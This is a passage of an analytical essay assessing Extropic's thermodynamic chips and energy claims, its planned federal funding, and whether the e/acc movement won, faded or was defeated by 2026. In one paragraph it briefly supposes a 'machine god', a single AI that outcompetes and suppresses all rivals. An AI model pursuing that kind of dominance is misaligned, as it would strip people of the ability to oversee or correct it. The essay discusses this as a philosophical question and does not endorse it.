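It is weak evidence about larger tasks, as the paper makes fairly clear. Reducing everything to black and white does not work for most data, and the paper describes it as naive to expect a grid with convenient wiring to model arbitrarily complicated datasets. Its first step beyond clothing pictures was a hybrid for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in which a conventional neural network translates between the photographs and the pbits. The hybrid matched a purely conventional model while using a neural network about a tenth of the size, and so about a tenth of the energy. In any such hybrid, the conventional network's energy use limits the total saving, however little the pbits use.

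Extropic's later publicity is less careful. The paper used "could", but *From One to One Billion* says the right workloads "can deliver up to 10,000x greater energy efficiency than GPUs". *Inside X0 and XTR-0* gives the same multiple for a different comparison, between one pbit flip and one floating-point addition. That figure describes a component, so it can't be read as a saving on a whole task.

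*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026), which cites the Extropic paper, gives a much higher theoretical energy saving, of about ten million times. Existing machines save less. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes an academic machine, unconnected to Extropic's chips, that was compared with a GPU on annealing, a search for low-energy states. With a million p-bits, it used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than the GPU to reach the target. A smaller machine, running above its normal speed on a problem one-twentieth the size, used under 2 per cent of the GPU's energy. As the paper notes, neither result shows the limit for a dedicated chip. Extropic's may well do better, but it could still fall far short of a 10,000-fold saving.

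### Language models

Most data-centre demand comes from transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, which run very well on GPUs. On 4 September 2026 Extropic published its first attempt to bring transformers to its own hardware, a family of models that Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes as "transformer-like".

Z1T uses the pbits differently because a transformer needs definite numbers. The chip averages the behaviour of its pbits over time and reads out the averages, and bundles of pbits represent low-precision integers. Each weight has 4 bits, so it can take sixteen values. Each output has only four incoming connections, while an output in a standard transformer layer typically has hundreds or thousands. Extropic replaced the usual attention mechanism, which lets a model relate distant words to each other, with a more local variant that suits the wiring. FPGA chips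 on the same board handle whatever the Z1 cannot.

Extropic estimates that this arrangement would use over 100 times less energy than an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The company calls the work preliminary and notes that it designed Z1 before it had transformers in mind. It also reports that its sparse models improve with size along a curve parallel to that of ordinary transformers. This is encouraging, but if there is a gap between the curves, a sparse model would have to be larger to predict text equally well and would lose part of its advantage. Extropic has released the training recipe and the weights of one of the larger models, so outsiders can check the quality of the models now, but they can't check the energy estimate until the chips are available.

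A hundredfold saving on language models would be worth far more than a 10,000-fold saving on black-and-white images of shirts. Both figures are estimates, though, and the hundredfold one is a hundred times smaller than the one Extropic publicizes.

### What the critics say, and what has run

Much of the public criticism is short, and some comes from parties with a stake in the matter. Normal Computing, which develops a rival kind of thermodynamic chip, objects in *AI inference needs new hardware* that probabilistic bits require users to train new models. Extropic does not really dispute this. It replies that today's AI algorithms were developed around GPUs, which became popular because they were good at graphics, and that different hardware would have produced different algorithms. That may be true, but customers still have to pay for the retraining. Extropic has tried to reduce this burden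 with Torx, a programming framework for random programs, and a planned compiler called Thermalizers that would translate those programs for its chips. However, Z1T is a new model that Extropic had to train.

*Extropic Unveils Thermodynamic 10,000x Energy Saving AI Chips*, on the news-summary site Improve the News, reports harsher objections from unnamed engineers. They regard XTR-0 as old "stochastic computing" under a new name, complain that it lacks scalable benchmarks, and expect small differences between supposedly identical circuits to cause problems. Extropic agrees that designs for such machines have existed in universities for decades, and claims only to be first with a scalable one that standard factories can make.

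On the third, Jelinčič and colleagues simulated about 200 copies of their random-bit circuit under each of three manufacturing conditions and found that it worked reliably. The company has also made and tested versions of X0 at two factories. These results are decent evidence for single circuits, but they don't show that a quarter of a million pbits will work reliably together. X0's circuits are also calibrated at the factory, which will be a larger job on Z1.

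The complaint about benchmarks is the hardest to answer. Real Extropic chips have run individual random circuits, simple algorithms that split the work with a conventional processor, and some example programs written in Torx. The clothing pictures came from simulations. Extropic plans to demonstrate Z1 on generative AI benchmarks, but it has sought federal money for that demonstration, among other things.

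### Energy and the "Second Amendment for AI"

Verdon connects the chip to his politics in two ways, the first of which is energy. In a July 2026 statement from Extropic (2026), he said that AI is speeding up exponentially and that energy is its "binding constraint". The statement measures a nation's strength by its total production of intelligence, defined as the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. Nuclear power would increase the watts generated, and Extropic's chip would increase the intelligence from each watt.

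Verdon sells a chip that uses less energy, although the cosmology of e/acc, the movement he founded, ranks civilizations by how much they use. He wants efficiency so that the same power station can run more AI, and he does not want power stations to close. Economists have known since the nineteenth century, when better steam engines raised Britain's coal consumption, that efficiency can increase the total use of a fuel. On that view, the chip serves e/acc whether or not it saves any electricity overall.

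His other argument is that people should own capable AI, and the computers it runs on, so that they don't depend on a system somebody else can censor or switch off. *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview in the libertarian magazine Reason, asked whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The US Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms, and one traditional defence of it is that armed citizens can resist a tyrannical government. Reason describes Extropic's purpose as getting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) to arrive quickly without any single corporation or government controlling it.

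A cheap chip that draws less than a watt would help. Extropic imagines hundreds or thousands of them in a battery-powered device the size of a phone. The argument is stronger now than at the time of the interview, because in June 2026 the government did cause a company to switch off two leading models for everybody. Still, owning a processor is of limited use without a good model to run on it, and the best models remain on their makers' servers. Chips also come from a few factories, which are much easier for governments to supervise than a hundred million gun owners. This objection is somewhat weaker for Extropic, because it uses older manufacturing processes that more factories offer.

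The analogy to the Second Amendment is also awkward for e/acc. It treats AI as a weapon, and American law restricts machine guns despite the amendment. Anyone who accepts the analogy concedes that some AI systems might be too dangerous for general ownership, and is then arguing about where to draw the line.

### The government as shareholder

On 29 July 2026 Extropic signed a letter of intent with the US Commerce Department for up to $75 million, more than five times its seed round. The funding falls under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the American semiconductor industry. *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, published by NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, puts the total for all seven at $874 million. The largest letter, for up to $300 million, went to the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries. In return for the money, the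 department will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company.

The funds would help Extropic bring the first Z1 clusters into operation and produce Z1.5 at an American factory. The letter is not binding, despite headlines that the company had received the money. The department still has to complete its checks and approve a final award, and Extropic would have to meet project milestones.

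Commerce does not appear to have announced a final award for Extropic by early December 2026, though it has done so for other companies. On 8 September it signed final awards worth $775 million with five companies for quantum computing, again with equity attached (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) records another on 24 November, worth up to $38 million.

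The deal fits poorly with e/acc's argument that central controllers know too little to steer well. Officials in Washington chose which unproven kinds of computer should get public money, including Verdon's. He thanked the Trump administration and promised to help "return the United States to compute dominance", though e/acc's thermodynamic argument gives no reason to favor one country.

In Verdon's defence, e/acc directed most of its anger at restrictions, and a subsidy is not a restriction. A non-controlling stake gives the government no power to run the company, and the department preserved some of the variety that e/acc prizes by spreading its money over seven technologies. Extropic's own defence is that federal programmes were the earliest large customers for the first integrated circuits, and that the government helped to create the American chip industry as "first customer and first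 investor".

The precedent is accurate about early customers. In the 1960s, the builders of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman missile needed small, light computers, and they bought early integrated circuits in quantities that no private buyer would then have matched. But they were buying parts for a specific machine and could see whether the circuits worked in it. The planned award would instead pay for research and give the state shares in a company whose main product has yet to run its main task. A Silicon Valley that grew from military orders is also poor evidence for the accelerationist view that technology advances fastest when governments leave it alone.

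## Whether the movement won, died or was defeated

By the time Verdon signed his letter of intent with the Commerce Department in July 2026, people online had been saying for months that his movement was dead. Others thought it had won so completely that nobody needed the name, or that its own side had betrayed it. All of them assumed that "e/acc" had gone out of fashion, which is probably true but harder to prove than one might expect.

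### How far the name has faded

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many X profiles carried the label in any year. The claim that it has faded rests on the impressions of people who read X and listen to technology podcasts, and who say they hardly come across it now. The peak is better documented. In December 2023 Studio Dirt reported "e/acc" in the bios and display names of Andreessen and Garry Tan, and put Verdon's following at 67,100. Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, also mentions the label in Andreessen's bio, but only as something he had put there earlier. Published accounts do not settle whether either man displays the label today. If both have removed it, that is weak evidence of what they believe, because adding it never committed them to much.

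A handful of articles fit the impression that writers now have to explain the name "e/acc" or can do without it, though they are too few to establish a trend. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, Lichtenberg (2023) wrote in Fortune that Andreessen was in effect posting "I told you so" in the form of "e/acc". In mid-2026 two technology sites attacked the industry's support for Trump. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls the supporters effective accelerationists and goes back to 2023 to explain the term. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* covers much the same ground at length and never mentions e/acc. By October, Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, was describing people who want to accelerate AI as the optimists within Rationalism, the movement around the LessWrong forum. This is an odd classification,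 because e/acc's founders set out to troll the Rationalists' allies in EA.

### Verdon's advocacy in 2026

Verdon himself still uses the label, posting as "Beff (e/acc)". In July 2026 he gave an interview to Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He gets a good deal of screen time as one of the optimists in the documentary *The AI Doc*. He also debated Vitalik Buterin, whose d/acc would favour defensive technologies, on a podcast run by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz.

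According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon argued for pushing progress forward as fast as possible, while Buterin wanted to accelerate more carefully so that power does not concentrate and people do not lose control. In a recording of more than an hour and a half, they spent about 21 minutes on thermodynamics, entropy and civilization before reaching their main disagreement. Verdon, at least, still starts his argument from cosmology. They spent about eight minutes on whether AI should slow down and another 18 on open source, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, which both men favour.

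A large part of the debate was about whether anyone can steer acceleration. It is awkward for Verdon to say that nobody can, because he promotes his company Extropic's cheap chips partly on the grounds that they would keep AI out of the control of any single corporation or government. He is choosing a technology for its effect on who holds power, which is the kind of choice d/acc recommends. He could answer that an entrepreneur who chooses a product is not planning for everybody, but Buterin does not want a central planner either, so their positions are closer than the debate's title suggests.

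Verdon also argued with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, over whether e/acc ends in a "machine god", a single AI so capable that nothing can compete with it. The founding texts support both answers. Their case against regulation depends on many AIs competing and correcting one another, which would stop if one of them won outright. But their cosmology also says that higher intelligence wins ever more resources, and nothing in the thermodynamics prevents one system from taking everything, since a single giant consumer of energy can produce as much entropy as a thousand small ones. Verdon's best available reply is his old point that central controllers see only part of a chaotic world and work from a crude model of it. The same would be true of a machine god, so it would probably make mistakes, but it could still suppress its rivals for a long time.

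All these signs of life involve Verdon. Some sceptics think e/acc barely existed as a movement. On their account, journalists wanted a colourful opponent for AI safety, critics kept talking about e/acc because it upset them, and trolls enjoyed playing the villain. If so, the invitations to Verdon show demand for a spokesman but are weak evidence of how many people he speaks for. This account probably goes too far for 2023, when prominent investors chose to display the label, but it is more plausible for 2026. Even his hosts seem to find the name less useful. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the version of the debate posted on the investment firm's main site on 9 April, gives Verdon's real name and leaves "e/acc" out of the title and summary.

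### The case that it won

Some people argue that e/acc went quiet because it succeeded. The movement had always claimed to describe what happens when nobody interferes with technology. In their view, its advocates had nothing left to argue for once a government took office promising not to interfere. They compare e/acc with art movements such as Futurism, which shocked people at first and then lost their audience as the world moved in their direction.

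Metcalf, a critic of accelerationism, reached a related conclusion in June 2025. He argued that a shared commitment to accelerationism united Trump and the technology billionaires, citing the orders that cleared obstacles for AI companies and Elon Musk's cuts to the civil service. However, he defines accelerationism as hastening the collapse of existing institutions. That definition fits Nick Land and the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin better than it fits Verdon, who wanted government out of the way of engineers and had no plan for replacing it. Metcalf grants that one could call the combination incoherent. His evidence shows that people who wanted fast AI development had power in Washington, but not that they took their ideas from e/acc.

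Maréchal (2026) argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that mainstream debate now treats certain conclusions as settled, such as that AI will transform work and world politics and that people can only adapt. The stranger beliefs behind those conclusions, she writes, including the hope that "posthumans" will succeed our species, go unmentioned because they sound too bizarre. This describes quite well how e/acc's policies could spread without its cosmology. But the family of beliefs Maréchal has in mind also includes effective altruism, which e/acc opposes, and effective altruists have been saying for years that AI will transform everything. If that idea has won, the victory belongs to both movements.

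The record in Congress is the strongest evidence that e/acc did not win. Five days after Metcalf's essay appeared, the Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The coalition spent the 2026 election cycle fighting for a national rulebook and still had none afterward. E/acc's side did better in the White House, and a supporter could fairly say that a three-year-old movement could not reasonably have expected more.

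### The case that people lost interest

Another explanation has more to do with fashion than power. In 2023, putting "e/acc" in a profile signalled that someone had seen how important AI would be. By 2026 almost everyone thought AI was important, so saying so no longer set anyone apart. Similarly, the skills of the early internet's hackers stopped being a mark of membership once most people were online. Those who favour this explanation add that the public mood soured. Students who had been excited by ChatGPT began to worry about finding jobs, and startup founders found that competitors could copy their products in a weekend.

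The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 51 per cent a year later and 50 per cent in June 2025. By this measure, concern rose before e/acc peaked in late 2023 and hardly changed while the label was supposedly dying, so general unease about AI cannot explain the timing by itself.

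Experts, too, were already uneasy in 2023, the year e/acc took off, though many were also hopeful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of computer scientists from that year in which about two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 38 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10 per cent or more.

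The evidence from 2026 suggests greater public hostility to AI, but Politico's poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity has no exact counterpart in Pew's series, so the two cannot be combined into a trend. Voters' rejection of data centres in November's ballot measures is firmer evidence of hostility because people acted on their views, though local worries about electricity and water explain some of those votes. Both the poll and the votes came after observers had declared e/acc dead.

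National opinion is also an indirect test of how the movement fared, because the e/acc label was meant for people in technology. Many of them adopted it in reaction to public criticism of their industry, so a hostile public might have made it more attractive to them, as it had in 2023.

The idea that AI became ordinary is more persuasive as an explanation of why people dropped the e/acc label from their profiles, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public grew alarmed. AI was not ordinary to the people who voted down data centres, or to the officials who, in June 2026, treated access to Anthropic's models as a matter of military intelligence. Enthusiasm about AI did become ordinary, at least in Silicon Valley, and that would be enough to make the label feel dated.

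### The case that its own government defeated it

404 Media used e/acc's favourite insult against the president and compared the movement's supporters to people who had methodically shot off their own toes. Techdirt made the charge in more detail, noting that in 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had said they feared a government that would restrict powerful AI models and choose winners. Two years later, Trump's administration was restricting models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Techdirt found no public sign that either investor regretted supporting him.

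The strongest support for this view comes from Dean Ball, who had worked in the White House on Trump's original AI policy. Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 was really a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. He reasoned that without a standard for what counts as safe, officials would refuse each time a laboratory asked to release a powerful model to the public.

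That prediction did not hold for long. The administration lifted both sets of restrictions within weeks, so any turn by Trump toward deceleration lasted less than a month. Ball's complaint about uncertainty has held up better than his forecast, because developers still cannot look up what would trigger the next letter. But an uncertain risk of a short delay is much less restrictive than the moratorium that e/acc's opponents wanted.

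The investors also had some warning. In the podcast that Techdirt quotes, Horowitz recalled Trump telling them over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to beat China. Horowitz called this view more correct than the Biden administration's, and said that regulation should wait until something happened that needed it. A model that can break into computer networks could reasonably count. Trump's policy in June 2026 was clumsier than anything the two men had endorsed, but it did not contradict what he had told them. A strict follower of e/acc, who opposed restrictions on principle, had better grounds to feel betrayed. However, there was no e/acc organisation to endorse Trump, and the movement backed him only in the sense that several rich sympathisers did.

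### The case that it was a cover

When the movement was at its height, the technology critic Molly White gave a simpler explanation in her newsletter, Citation Needed. She called e/acc and EA a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's usual impulses. She observed that Silicon Valley's philosophies all seem to favour their followers' getting rich, and asked where to find the former billionaires who had adopted such an "-ism" and concluded that their fortunes were indefensible. She thought Andreessen wanted to return to a time when people revered technology founders and governments left them alone. She also argued that a movement promising enormous future benefits distracts from present harms, such as biased algorithms and badly paid data work.

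Verdon and Andreessen both had financial interests in line with e/acc's ideas. Verdon started Extropic a month after the first newsletter, and Andreessen's firm invests in the industry he wants to free from regulation. White's question about billionaires is also fair, although she concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly.

The doctrine itself fits less well with the view that e/acc was a cover for lobbying. A lobbyist who wanted a respectable cover would not have written that he had no particular allegiance to biological life, and Andreessen had to drop that part to make his manifesto presentable. The call for open models also goes against the interests of companies that sell access to closed ones. It seems more likely that a few engineers held odd beliefs and investors adopted the parts they could use.

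Techdirt's version of the charge is that the investors wanted access to power above all. They complained on the podcast that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden. They had asked at least half a dozen times to see Gary Gensler, who ran the securities regulator, and failed each time. Trump gave them a three-hour dinner. Jason Calacanis, an investor in the same circles, told an interviewer that business people resented Biden because he "didn't return their calls". He said they would put up with tariffs if they had access and could shape policy.

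Calacanis acknowledged that he was explaining other people's motives. Even on his account, people seek access in order to influence policy, so the two motives are hard to separate. The two investors' later spending is also evidence against Techdirt's argument. They were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, whose support for Democrats annoyed the White House. Those donations fit a desire for Congress to override state AI laws better than a desire only to be close to the president.

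### The case that it still shapes AI

O'Neill and colleagues, economists critical of growth, write that accelerationism is currently influencing AI development. Their summary of e/acc follows Andreessen's manifesto much more closely than the founders' newsletter, and they are most troubled by e/acc's faith in markets. They object that e/acc would have an eighteenth-century economic system manage a twenty-first-century technology, and that it neglects the need for social innovation. They propose nearly the opposite of e/acc: caps on resource use, AI treated as a commons, and an economy that aims for enough instead of the maximum.

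The paper criticizes the ideas clearly but does not demonstrate their influence. It does not identify a decision at any laboratory that would have gone differently without e/acc. According to its own figures, the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. That growth began twelve years before e/acc emerged, and competition between companies is enough to keep it going.

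E/acc may have helped prevent a slowdown without adding any speed, by making caution unfashionable among engineers and investors just as governments were first considering rules. Critics and supporters both find this plausible, but it is nearly impossible to confirm because the effect would not be visible in a chart of computing power. The main American rule of 2023, Biden's reporting order, was also too modest to have slowed anyone much.

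### Which verdicts can be true together

Much of the disagreement arises because people are judging different parts of e/acc. Those who say it won are mostly talking about its policies, while those who say people lost interest are talking about its name. Both can be right, because officials can adopt much of what a movement stood for even as its name goes out of fashion, just as few people call themselves suffragists in countries where women vote.

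The victory and fashion accounts give different reasons for the label's decline, and events in 2026 allow a rough test. If people dropped the label because they had won, they should have picked it up again when the government took Anthropic's models offline, which was the most direct attack on e/acc's programme since the movement began. Verdon kept using the name, but the investors who had once displayed it did not conspicuously return to it, and Techdirt reported only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. This slightly favours the fashion explanation, but the test is weak because the restrictions ended within weeks and the investors may have preferred to complain in private.

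The claims that the movement won and that it was defeated conflict more directly, since both concern the same administration's policies, but they are easier to reconcile when the events are dated. In 2025 the White House gave accelerationists most of what they asked for, within the limits of presidential power. In June 2026 it did something they had feared Biden would do, but by mid-July it had largely backed down.

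The hostility to EA lasted throughout the period, so "decel president" sounds wrong even for June. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the promise that America "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". EA, which Verdon opposed, had become better known than e/acc. One reason may be that EA has foundations and staff for officials to attack.

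The sharpest disagreement is between White and O'Neill's team. White thinks philosophies like e/acc are better suited to justifying choices after the fact than to influencing important decisions. O'Neill and colleagues think accelerationism affects how people build AI now. If e/acc only justified decisions already made, it cannot also have shaped them. A middle position is that a justification has effects of its own, because it recruits engineers who would not work for money alone and gives legislators something better to cite than a donor's interests. On that view, e/acc would still have mattered in 2023, but by 2026 the industry had a justification that was more persuasive in Washington, the race with China.
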